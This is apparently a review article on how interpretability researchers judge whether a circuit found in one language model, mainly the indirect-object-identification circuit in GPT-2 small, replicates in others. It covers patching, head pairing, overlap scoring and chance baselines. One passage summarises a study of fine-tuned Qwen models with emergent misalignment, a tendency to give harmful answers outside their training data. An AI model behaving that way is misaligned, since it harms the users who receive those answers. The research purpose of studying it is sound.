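# When a circuit found in one language model counts as replicated in another

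## What is being claimed when a circuit is said to replicate

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out the computations inside it. Researchers often give their explanations in the form of a circuit, which is a small subset of a model's components, with the connections between them, that produces one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Much of the detailed work is on one small model at a time. A circuit first described in one model, the source model, replicates if the model being tested for it, the target model, also has it. Whether it does depends on what researchers claimed about the circuit in the source model, and on which of those claims could hold at all for a network with different weights, more layers or a different vocabulary.

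### Transformers as graphs of components

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the transformer outputs a score, or logit, for every token that could come next. Each token starts out as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer adds more vectors to it. The running total at each position is the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel that does no processing itself and that all layers read from and add to.

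Two kinds of component read from the stream and add to it. An attention head moves information from one position to another. It compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each token so far and turns the results into weights, called the attention pattern. It then combines information from those tokens according to the weights, transforms it, and adds the result to the current token's stream. Anything that changes the query therefore changes where the head attends. An MLP block is a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block. Researchers label its 144 heads by layer and number, counting from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9.

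A model can be described as a computational graph, with its components as nodes and the routes between them as edges. The graph is dense because the residual stream is the sum of everything earlier components wrote to it. For example, a head in layer 9 of GPT-2 small can read the output of any of the 108 heads in layers 0 to 8. A circuit is a small part of this graph, and researchers find it by intervening on the model and observing how its output changes.

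The usual example is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given the prompt "John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", a competent model continues with "Mary". Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" gives a counterfactual prompt whose correct continuation is "John". The logit difference, the score of "Mary" minus the score of "John", should be positive on the original prompt and negative on the counterfactual.

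Ablation overwrites a component's output with something uninformative, to see what depends on it. Zero is the simplest replacement, but later components may rely on the output's usual size, so many researchers use an average over other prompts. Activation patching is more selective. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, break it into three runs. The experimenter runs the model on the original prompt and stores its activations, runs it on the counterfactual, and then runs the counterfactual again with one component's output replaced by the stored value. The score is the share of the logit difference (LD) that the replacement restores:

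(LD patched − LD counterfactual) / (LD original − LD counterfactual)

If the logit difference is 3 on the original and −3 on the counterfactual, and patching one head brings it to 0, the patch has restored half of the behaviour. The same experiment also works in the other direction, by patching counterfactual activations into a run on the original prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that the two directions test different things. Restoring the behaviour shows that an activation is sufficient for it, and breaking the behaviour shows that the activation is necessary; neither result implies the other. They also point out that patching can only find components sensitive to whatever differs between the two prompts. In the IOI pair above, both prompts repeat a name, so patching would miss a component that detects only that a name is repeated,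 regardless of which name it is.

Patching a head ordinarily affects everything after it. To test a single edge, researchers use path patching, which lets the altered output reach one chosen receiver and holds the other heads fixed.

### The IOI circuit in GPT-2 small

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, used these methods to trace how GPT-2 small performs the task. Across 100,000 generated sentences, the model scored the correct name above the other one 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. Working backwards from the output, they identified 26 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes.

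| Class | Heads | Role on the example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write its position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Signal the same repetition by attending to the token after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, read that signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
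| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

The algorithm finds the names, discards the one that occurs twice, and outputs the one that remains. At the second "John", the duplicate-token and induction heads write a signal that this name has appeared before. The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) carry the signal to the last token and write it into the name movers' queries. This lowers the name movers' attention to "John", so they copy "Mary" instead. Wang and colleagues found that the S-inhibition heads transmit both which name to avoid and which position to avoid. The position signal matters more, since inverting it lowered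 the logit difference by about two and a half times as much as inverting the name signal.

The evidence is stronger for some parts of the IOI circuit than for others, which matters when looking for the same parts in another model. It is strong for the name movers. Wang and colleagues computed what each head's output would be if it attended fully to a name, and that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They left out several checks on the duplicate-token and induction heads for lack of time. Induction heads normally continue a repeated sequence by copying the token that followed last time, but in this circuit their output serves as a pointer to a position. A head in the target model might therefore pass the standard test for induction without being part of that model's IOI circuit.

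Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they ablated all three name movers. They expected the behaviour to collapse, but the logit difference fell by only 5% because other heads compensated. They kept the eight with the largest effect, using a 2% cut-off that they call arbitrary, and only four of the eight closely resemble name movers. The figure of 26 heads therefore depends partly on the cut-off. The circuit also leaves out the MLP blocks, which stayed active in all the main experiments. Removing any single block after the first did little harm, but removing all the later blocks together destroyed the behaviour.

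Wang and colleagues judged their circuit by three criteria that later work has adopted. A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the whole model when everything outside it is ablated. It is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, and minimal if every component in it contributes something. If a model has two separate mechanisms that are each enough for the task, a circuit containing only one of them is faithful but incomplete. An experimenter can reveal the omission by disabling that mechanism in the full model, which will still perform the task. The IOI circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference and failed the hardest tests of completeness, so even the best-known circuit in the field only approximates what its own model does.

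It is still a standard test case. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used the same task in the same model, partly because a one-word answer is easy to score and the names, places and sentence templates vary in a controlled way.

### Why "the same circuit" has no obvious meaning

The expectation that findings like these recur goes back to work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed the universality hypothesis, that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. A feature here is a direction in a layer's activations that responds to some describable property of the input. Their circuits connect features, whereas the IOI circuit connects attention heads. They had seen detectors for curves, and for boundaries between coarse and fine texture, in four vision networks with different designs. They called this evidence anecdotal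 and said that better evidence would require characterising several features in detail, showing that those features form in many models, and then showing that the same pattern of weights connects them in each. Correlation would not be enough, because a detector for fur and a detector for dogs' bodies could respond to much the same pictures and still be different features.

If the universality hypothesis held in its strongest sense, Olah and colleagues wrote, one could imagine a "periodic table of visual features". If it were mostly false, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important models and hope these stopped changing every year. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, make the same point about language models, where researchers found many circuits in small or toy networks and would otherwise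 have to work them out again for each large one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still list universality among the field's hypotheses.

Wang and colleagues encountered this problem in the paper that introduced the IOI circuit. In a preliminary look at GPT-2 medium, the next larger model in the family, they again found a sparse set of heads that directly affect the output. But some of these heads did not attend to the two names, which suggested that they behave in a more complicated way than the name movers. The definition of a circuit does not settle whether this is a partial replication or a failed one.

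Replication cannot require heads with the same numbers to do the same work in both models. In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a researcher who finds two "noun phrase heads" in a small model, heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. Trott then asks what another researcher should expect in a retrained copy. There is no reason to expect heads 1 and 2 again, because the heads of a layer run side by side and the model adds up their outputs, so swapping two of them, along with their weights, leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Directions in the residual stream are similarly arbitrary, because, as Elhage and colleagues note, one can rotate the whole space, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, without changing what the model does. Two networks could therefore compute the same thing with weights that look nothing alike.

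Layers are ordered, so "layer 9" is a meaningful location within one model, but it means less when comparing models. The ninth layer is near the end of a 12-layer network and early in a 48-layer one, and nobody knows in advance whether absolute or relative depth is the better guide. A model may also have too few heads. Pythia-14M, the smallest model Trott studied, has six layers of four heads each, so its 24 heads cannot contain a 26-head circuit. If it performed the task, it would have to use fewer heads, perhaps by combining roles that separate heads perform in GPT-2 small. Tokenizers differ too. Wang and colleagues used only names one token long so that positions would line up across sentences. If a target model's tokenizer splits some of those names, the model has two positions where the original description has one.

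Before comparing two circuits, a researcher needs a rule for pairing the parts of one model with the parts of the other. The choice of rule partly determines whether the circuit counts as replicated.

### Kinds of replication

Repeating a study on the same model is different from testing its claim on a new one. Zhang and Nanda repeated the IOI study on GPT-2 small. They patched the model's heads one at a time, using the counterfactual described above, and counted a head as detected if its effect lay two standard deviations from the average. Every head they detected belonged to the published circuit. But with the logit difference as their measure, they found only one of the three name movers, three of the four S-inhibition heads and neither of the two main duplicate-token heads. When they corrupted the second name with random noise instead of swapping it, they detected a different set of heads.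 They concluded that recovering the full circuit takes path patching and a lot of manual inspection.

If the same quick method had found only one name mover in another model, a researcher could easily have concluded that the circuit transfers poorly, even though the method does no better on the model the circuit came from. A mismatch counts against replication only to the extent that it exceeds what the method misses in the source model.

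Tests on new models vary in how much those models differ from the original. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) defines a model instance by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, which gives a rough scale for that difference. Models that differ only in random seed share their architecture and data but start from different random weights. Models of different sizes within a family share data and general design but differ in depth, width and number of heads. Models from different families usually differ in data, tokenizer and training recipe.

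A change of architecture can alter the computational graph. The toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes IOI runs on models from six families. In two of these models, Pythia-1.4B and Phi-2, the attention heads and the MLP block of a layer run in parallel. The MLP block therefore does not receive the output of the heads in its own layer, and the edge that connects them in GPT-2 small has no counterpart. Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. GPT-2 small adds a learned position vector to each token at the start, whereas several of the others encode position by rotating queries and keys inside the attention heads. This difference could matter because the IOI circuit relies heavily on a position signal.

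*CircuitKIT* describes IOI as a mechanism whose circuit is in principle independent of architecture, but its experiments do not test this. An automatic search produced a circuit for each model, and every reported measure (patching, ablation, comparison with random and size-matched subgraphs, and stability under resampled data) applies to one model at a time. Such a search returns some subgraph for any model, so finding one in each of two models does not show that they share the same circuit.

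Trott considers the objection that such tools make generalisation unnecessary because researchers could analyse every new model from scratch. Trott replies that they would still need a vocabulary for describing how the resulting circuits agree and differ.

### Five axes of correspondence

Trott borrows vocabulary from neuroscience for comparing circuits across models. No two brains match cell for cell, but neuroscientists still generalise about types of cell by their connections, their activity or the genes they express. Circuits in two models might likewise correspond along any of five axes.

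Functional correspondence means that components in both models meet the same functional definition, wherever they are in each model; for example, ablating them has similar effects on behaviour. Positional correspondence means that they occupy similar layers, counted either absolutely or as a fraction of the model's depth. Developmental correspondence means that they emerge at a similar point in training. Relational correspondence means that they interact with other components in similar ways, as S-inhibition heads would if they acted on name movers in both models. Configurational correspondence means that they occupy similar regions of the space of possible weights or activations.

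Trott regards function as the minimal standard and probably the only strictly necessary one. Agreement along several of the other axes makes it more plausible that two circuits are alike in more than their results. Induction heads show this kind of agreement. They appear in models of many sizes, at similar stages of training and similar relative depths, and always together with a previous-token head.

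To see how the axes apply in practice, Trott examined previous-token heads, the type at the start of the IOI circuit's induction route, in Pythia, a suite of open models built for this kind of research. The comparison was meant to be easy. It covered nine random seeds at each of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, all trained on the same data, with 16 checkpoints from each training run. For every head, the study computed the average share of attention going from each token to the one immediately before it, across ten English stories.

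Strong previous-token attention appeared at about the same point in all four model sizes, after roughly 1,000 of 143,000 training steps, or about 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to every model accounted for 95% of the variance. In larger models, this attention appeared slightly earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak. The trajectories of two seeds of the same size correlated at 0.99 on average, and those of different sizes at 0.95. However, any two curves that climb once and then level off will correlate strongly, so the shared starting point is more informative than these correlations.

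The heads' positions were less consistent. Across seeds of the 14-million-parameter model, the heads tended to form in layer 3 or layer 4. Across model sizes, their positions were not very consistent, with some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Requiring the same layer would therefore reject some pairs of models that differ only in their random starting weights, even for about the simplest kind of head there is.

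The study measured where heads attend but did not intervene on them, a limit that Trott acknowledges. Its timing curves also follow whichever head scores highest at each checkpoint. They establish that these models acquire a head with this attention pattern at about the same time. The study did not test whether the heads perform the same function in each model, which is the axis Trott treats as indispensable.

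Researchers who say that a circuit has replicated generally rely on one of three standards. A structural match requires corresponding components and connections. A functional match requires the same roles and causal effects, regardless of where the components are located. An algorithmic match requires the same algorithm, whatever components carry it out. Whether a given circuit counts as replicated then depends on four disputed points: what a difference in structure means, how faithful and complete the circuit must be in the target model, which input changes the match must survive, and how far to trust a published record that favours successes.

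## The case for requiring the same components and wiring

A structural match, with corresponding components and connections, is the most demanding of the three standards. The simplest argument for requiring it comes from the definition of a circuit. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a task-relevant subgraph of the model's computation. If a circuit is a subgraph, two models share one only if their subgraphs match. Models that carry out the same steps through different connections share an algorithm, which is a weaker and different finding.

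Another argument is that researchers can easily read a role into a head after the fact. They name heads after what they appear to do on the prompts examined, and a large model has hundreds of heads in which to look for a name mover. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) compares published role labels with those of an AI agent that ran its own experiments. The agent's label differed for head 2.6 of Pythia-160M, which earlier work on IOI had labelled a previous-token head. On 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The head may still behave as labelled on IOI prompts, but then the label depends on which prompts the researcher chose.

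Even a head with the right attention pattern may do little for the task. In *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, Xu (2026) searched three models for heads that attend the way the IOI heads do, then ablated the five best candidates for each role. In Pythia-1B, ablating the five name-mover candidates raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.7 points (standard deviation 4) for random heads from the same layers. The name-mover candidates may be part of a backup route, since ablating them together with the S-inhibition candidates lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for the S-inhibition candidates alone. Xu's set-up needs some caution because GPT-2 small preferred the correct name on only 57% of the prompts, far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues measured.

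Interventions would catch both kinds of mislabelling, and a functional standard can require them too. Requiring the same graph adds more claims that could prove false. For example, if the source circuit has an edge from the S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, path patching can show that the target model has no such effect. The claim that the target model "has name movers and some way of suppressing the repeated name" is much harder to refute.

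The standard is easiest to apply to models that began as the same network. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with emergent misalignment, a tendency to give harmful answers well outside the narrow data used for fine-tuning. Tracing each version separately turned up some of the same head locations. Replacing the contributions of five selected heads in each version with those from the original model reduced misaligned answers more than doing the same for control heads in the same layers. At the three shared locations, activations transplanted from another version reproduced the effect of the recipient's own heads. The comparison needed no rule for pairing heads because a given head number refers to the same original head in all three versions, which is not the case for separately trained models.

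### Pairing components that have no shared names

Researchers have used several rules for matching the parts of one model to the parts of another. One is to match parts by role, often within a limited range of depths. *D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer*, a written protocol for comparing circuits across sizes of GPT-2, replaces "head 9.6" with name movers at a relative depth of 0.6 to 0.8. A simpler rule uses relative depth alone, so layer 6 of 12 corresponds to layer 12 of 24.

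Researchers can also compare weights. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes each head by two matrix products, one that determines where the head attends and one that determines what it copies. These products do not depend on the arbitrary coordinates a head uses internally. After aligning the two models' residual streams, the method computes a distance between every head in one model and every head in the other, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the smallest total distance. The comparison is easiest for retrained copies of one architecture, whose matrices have the same dimensions.

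The remaining option is to run both models on the same text and pair the components whose activity is most similar. Attention patterns are convenient for this because they are defined over token positions, which match across the two models as long as both tokenizers split the text the same way.

### Scoring the overlap

With a pairing in place, the usual score is the Jaccard overlap of the two circuits' nodes or edges. Suppose a researcher groups the heads of two models into the IOI roles and finds these connections:

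| Edge | Source model | Target model |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token → induction | yes | yes |
| Induction → S-inhibition | yes | yes |
| Duplicate-token → S-inhibition | yes | no |
| S-inhibition → name mover | yes | yes |
| S-inhibition → negative name mover | yes | no |
| Name mover → output | yes | yes |
| Negative name mover → output | yes | yes |
| Duplicate-token → name mover | no | yes |

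The source graph has seven edges. The target graph has five of them and one new one, so the edge overlap is 5/8, or 0.63. The node overlap is 1, because all six roles occur in both models. *D07* instead divides the shared parts by the size of the target circuit alone, which gives 5/6, or 0.83, for these edges.

*D07 — Cross-Scale Transfer* treats an overlap above 70% as a sign of "genuine algorithmic structure", and 40 to 70% as a sign that the core transfers while the periphery varies. But the same two graphs can fall into different bands depending on the denominator used to calculate the overlap. Grouping heads into roles also hides detail. In GPT-2 small, the single edge from S-inhibition to name mover stands for up to 12 connections between individual heads, and a target model with only one of those connections could still receive full credit for the edge.

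An overlap score means little without the score that chance would produce. If two circuits of k edges are random draws from the same E possible edges, they share k²/E edges on average. Dividing by the number of edges in either circuit gives an expected Jaccard overlap of about

k / (2E − k)

GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges if the query, key and value inputs of each head count separately. Two random circuits of 200 edges would share about one edge, for an overlap of 0.003. The model has only 144 heads, so two random sets of 26 heads would overlap by about 0.10. The same overlap between the two sets of edges would be more than 30 times the chance level.

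Uniform random draws are still too lenient a baseline, because important components tend to cluster in certain layers. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026), which compares the heads behind sycophancy and lying, also tests its overlaps against random sets matched by layer. Some components also matter for almost every task. In the Gemma-2 models, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.62 to 1.00 between the component-level circuits for different tasks. A useful baseline is therefore the overlap with the target model's circuit for an unrelated task. The highest overlap that can realistically be expected may be well below 1, since circuits for variants of one task in one model share on average only 0.30 to 0.66 of their top edges, according to *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026).

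### How a pairing rule can build in the match

If researchers pair heads by role and search the whole target model for a head that fits each role, they are almost certain to find high node overlap, so only the edges can count as evidence of replication. Similarly, if they pair each source head with the most similar of many candidates, the average similarity rises with the number of candidates, even when the two models have nothing in common.

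The risk is greatest when the pairing is learned. Shao and colleagues start with an importance score for each of the 528 heads and MLP blocks in a 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model. They use a matrix with 369,600 adjustable entries to convert these into scores for the 700 components of the 3-billion-parameter version. They train the matrix so that the high-scoring components of the larger model reproduce its normal output while the others receive activations from a counterfactual prompt. Some setting of the entries would convert any single source circuit into any target circuit, so success on the training task is weak evidence that the two circuits correspond.

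Shao and colleagues therefore also trained the matrix on five tasks and tested it on a sixth. They scored each predicted circuit by its faithfulness averaged over circuit sizes. On IOI, the learned matrix scored 0.31, compared with 0.25 for an untrained matrix and 0.28 for a circuit found directly in the larger model. The gain was larger on addition, from 0.25 with the untrained matrix to 0.51 with the learned one. Pairing components by type and relative depth did no better than the untrained matrix on any of the six tasks.

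They also shuffled the source scores before applying the trained matrix, which should remove any benefit from knowing the source circuit. Scores on four of the six tasks fell to within 0.03 of the untrained level. But the score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, was still 0.40, compared with 0.47 for the unshuffled version trained on the other tasks. Much of the apparent transfer on ARC-Easy therefore seems to come from the matrix itself. Without this control, that transfer would have looked like evidence that the two models' circuits correspond.

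A pairing rule is therefore part of the success criterion. Researchers need to choose the rule before scoring the match, and to show that it doesn't produce a match when the source circuit is scrambled or belongs to another task.

### Heads in retrained models

Structural agreement should be easiest to find between models that differ only in their random seed. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained 26 variants of a GPT-style model from scratch, with 50 runs of each variant with two, four or eight layers and five runs of each 12-layer variant the size of GPT-2 small. They matched each attention head in one run to the head in the same layer of another run whose attention patterns were most similar on a fixed set of prompts. They then averaged each head's best similarities over the other runs, with 1 meaning identical patterns.

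In an eight-layer model, the average score was 1.0 in layer 1 but about 0.70 in layer 5. The least stable layer in the eight- and 12-layer models was usually between 40% and 80% of the way through the network. The S-inhibition heads of GPT-2 small, a central part of the best-known circuit, are in this range, where individual heads recur least reliably. Allowing matches in any layer raised the scores only slightly.

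Part of the dip may come from the pairing rule. Heads in early and late layers resemble their neighbours, so a close match is easy to find there, whereas heads in the middle are more distinctive. Without a chance level for each layer, it is hard to tell how much agreement a score of 0.70 represents. The scores also measure only where heads attend, not what they write or which components read it.

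Bali and colleagues found the residual stream more consistent across runs than the heads that write to it. They also found that training with AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient update, made heads in the deeper models more stable and left the quality of the models' predictions nearly unchanged. Two models may therefore fail a strict head-for-head comparison because of a training setting that barely affects what they can do.

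### From GPT-2 small to larger versions

Wang and colleagues had left the status of the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium unclear. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced the circuit there with path patching and found all the kinds of component described in GPT-2 small. They reported that the circuit replicates with minor differences.

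Because of one of those differences, the two circuits match better in their roles than in their wiring. The negative name movers in GPT-2 small attend to the names in general. In GPT-2 medium, head 19.1 attends only to the second mention of the repeated name and lowers that name's score. It has a larger direct effect on the logit difference than any other head, and it depends on different heads from those that steer the ordinary name movers.

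Merullo and colleagues gave no overall score for this agreement. They called putting an exact number on circuit similarity "a very complex task", partly because researchers haven't agreed on how to decide which components belong to a circuit. They did report that IOI and a task about the colours of objects share 78% of their heads within GPT-2 medium, but that figure depends on a cut-off at the top 2% of heads.

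Their check of GPT-2 Large and XL also compares the two tasks within each model, and covers only the heads that act directly on the output. Five of the ten most important heads were the same for both tasks in Large, and none were in XL. If the top ten were picked at random, the expected overlap would be about 0.14 heads in Large, which has 720, and 0.08 in XL, which has 1,200. The overlap in Large is therefore far above chance, while XL's result is indistinguishable from chance. Even so, five of the top IOI heads in XL acted as movers or negative movers on both tasks. These results suggest that larger models are less likely to reuse exactly the same heads across tasks, but they don't show whether Large and XL have the wiring found in GPT-2 small, which the check did not test.

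### Edge overlap across model families

The most direct attempt to score wiring across families comes from Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*. Their nodes are features extracted from MLP blocks, and they leave attention heads out. They paired features by how strongly their activations correlate and then computed the Jaccard overlap of the edges:

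| Models compared | Modular arithmetic | Factual questions | Pronoun resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 and Pythia | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| GPT-2 and Llama | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| Pythia and Llama | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| Llama-7B and Llama-70B | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

These scores would be impressive for separately trained models, but the paper reports no chance baseline, no confidence intervals and no test of the pairing rule. The scores also conflict with the paper's own circuit sizes. For modular arithmetic, the circuit has 3,412 edges in Llama-7B and 8,923 in Llama-70B. Even if every edge of the smaller circuit recurred in the larger one, the Jaccard overlap could not exceed 3,412/8,923, or 0.38, but the table gives 0.82. For factual questions, the limit is 0.53 and the table gives 0.74.

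The scores would be possible if several edges in the larger model counted as one, but Uddin and colleagues don't describe such a rule. The scores as reported are therefore not usable evidence that different model families share wiring.

### Whether depth is a reliable guide

Studies that compare whole layers give some support to pairing by relative depth. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) finds that corresponding layers of models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B tend to place the same texts close together. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) finds that early layers align with early layers and late with late in Llama-3.2 and Qwen-2.5 models. A single layer of a shallower model often corresponds to several consecutive layers of a deeper one. But a circuit is a small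 part of what a layer does, so it may not follow the general trend.

In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) ablated heads one at a time on IOI in three Pythia and three Qwen2.5 models. The most important head was in the middle layers or somewhat later in the Pythia models. In Qwen2.5, it was in the last layer of the smallest model and the first layer of the two larger ones. This is weak evidence that the IOI circuit itself moved, because damage to the first layer can disrupt almost any task. In one model Xu tested, ablating five random first-layer heads cut accuracy on a sequence-completion task by 57 points on average. Venkatesh's random control heads came only from middle layers, so they do not rule out this general disruption.

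*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) gives better evidence of a shift. Wilam compared Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops and imports. For each construct, Wilam collected the MLP neurons that fired on every prompt containing it, then removed those that also fired when the keyword appeared only as text, such as in a comment. The share of neurons that remained measures how much of the circuit is specific to the construct.

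The ranking of constructs by how specific their circuits are was largely similar in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. The specific share peaked at different relative depths, though. For both languages, the peak was at layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek (about 20% of the way through) and at about layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen (about 64%). With only two models, Wilam could not separate the effects of architecture, training data and random initialisation. But pairing these models' layers by relative depth would compare DeepSeek's most specific layers with layers well before Qwen's peak, and could miss a correspondence even for constructs that both models represent distinctly.

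## The case for requiring the same roles and causal effects

Under the functional standard, a circuit counts as replicated if the target model has heads that fill the same roles and have the same effects when researchers intervene on them. A shift in depth like the one Wilam found does not count against replication. Researchers who hold this standard claim that a division of labour carries over from one model to another. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) describe their result this way, saying that the computation is the same in all three models they studied but the heads that fill each role vary.

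The best argument for requiring the same roles and causal effects, rather than the same heads, is that heads can change roles even within one model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the heads of Pythia-160M through 300 billion tokens of training. Head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over the role, and the model continued to perform IOI. A standard that requires the same heads would imply that the model lost its circuit when head 4.6 changed roles.

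Larger models also tend to use more heads for the same role. Across the Pythia models, the average number of components in the IOI circuit correlates with model size at 0.72. Pairing heads one to one would therefore leave some of the larger model's heads unmatched, even if every role appeared in both models.

### Testing the IOI roles in Pythia

The study by Tigges and colleagues is older and uses models that are small by current standards, but it shows clearly how to apply the functional standard. They first looked for a circuit in each model, using a gradient-based method to estimate how much the output would change if each edge carried its counterfactual value. They then searched for the smallest set of top-scoring edges that kept at least 80% of the model's performance on the task. This narrows down where to look but does not establish what any head does.

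To assign roles, they required a head to pass two tests: a score above 10% on a measure specific to the role, and a drop in the logit difference when they ablated the head. For name movers, the measure is the copy score, which is how often the head passes the copying test from the original IOI study. For copy-suppression heads, which lower the score of words the model already expects, they removed everything the head does except suppression and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

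score = 1 − (change when only suppression is left) / (change when the whole head is ablated)

A head that does nothing but suppress would score 1, because removing the rest of its behaviour would change nothing.

The 10% threshold is low. The name movers in GPT-2 small scored above 95%, and even an average head in that model might have passed. Tigges and colleagues report that the heads that passed were a small set responsible for most of the direct effect on the output. They concede that such thresholds "can be arbitrary" but defend theirs because they applied it consistently across checkpoints. That makes comparisons within Pythia fair, but it does not show that a Pythia head scoring 15% has the same role as head 9.9 of GPT-2 small.

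They then used path patching to measure how much of each step the labelled heads account for. For a given receiver, such as the name movers, the ratio is:

(total absolute effect of the labelled heads on the receiver) / (total absolute effect of all heads on the receiver)

| Step | How a sending head qualifies | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Name movers and copy-suppression heads → output | Copy or copy-suppression score above 10% | Above 70% |
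| S-inhibition heads → name movers | Removing its position signal lowers the logit difference and shifts the name movers' attention from the correct name to the repeated one | Generally above 50% |
| Induction and duplicate-token heads → S-inhibition heads | Above-average induction or duplicate-token score, then a check by hand | Generally above 50% |

The ratios stayed fairly level throughout training in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, even as individual heads gained and lost their roles. This excludes Pythia-70M, which does not learn the task.

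The evidence is strongest for the S-inhibition heads, whose definition specifies both what the head sends and how the receiver responds. It is weakest for the step before them. If half of all heads scored above average and the effects were spread evenly, the labelled heads would account for 50% of the total effect by chance. Tigges and colleagues give no ratio for randomly chosen heads, so it is hard to know how far above chance a ratio of 50% or 60% is.

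Absolute effects also hide the direction of each effect. Suppose two labelled heads each raise the logit difference by 1 and an unlabelled head lowers it by 0.5. The ratio is 2/2.5, or 80%. It would still be 80% if one of the labelled heads lowered the logit difference by 1 instead. A high ratio therefore shows that the known roles account for most of the total absolute effect at a step, but not that they change the logit difference in the same direction as in the source model.

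### How many differences one algorithm can absorb

Tigges and colleagues found two differences between the circuits in Pythia and GPT-2 small. The circuit in Pythia-160M has no duplicate-token heads, although the circuits in the larger Pythia models have them. Copy-suppression heads hurt performance in GPT-2 small by lowering the score of the correct name, but they help in Pythia by lowering the score of the repeated name.

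The missing duplicate-token heads are the easier difference to accept. In GPT-2 small, the induction heads send the same signal, so Pythia-160M lacks one of two routes to the S-inhibition heads, but the step still takes place.

The change of sign is harder to classify. Tigges and colleagues explain that the model already strongly predicts both names by the time these heads act, and that the heads suppress the one that occurs most often. The heads perform the same local operation in both models, but with opposite effects on the answer. Their role therefore carries over only if it is defined by the operation rather than by its effect on the task. Head 19.1 of GPT-2 medium also lowers the score of the repeated name, so the difference does not match the division between model families.

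Tigges and colleagues treat these as small differences within a broad similarity, and conclude that the algorithm tends to replicate across scale. They did not say in advance how many mismatches would have counted against this conclusion. Without such a limit, researchers can always loosen the description until it fits. "Find the names, discard the repeated one, output the other" fits GPT-2 small and every Pythia model that learned the task, but it does little more than describe the task, so any model that gives the right answer would satisfy it.

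A better test of replication is which predictions about interventions still hold in the second model. Someone who knew only the circuit in GPT-2 small would correctly predict that disrupting the S-inhibition heads' position signal in Pythia draws the name movers towards the wrong name. They would wrongly predict that ablating Pythia's copy-suppression heads improves performance. Reporting that the main route replicated and that one role had the opposite effect is more informative than reporting that the two models share an algorithm.

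Tigges and colleagues manually analysed the circuit in the fully trained Pythia-160M, following the original IOI procedure, and then used the ratios to test for that circuit at other checkpoints and sizes. The ratios therefore support replication within Pythia, while the claim that the circuit replicates the one in GPT-2 small depends on the less formal manual analysis. As they acknowledge, all the Pythia models share an architecture and training set-up, so the results may not extend to other model families.

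### The same roles in other model families

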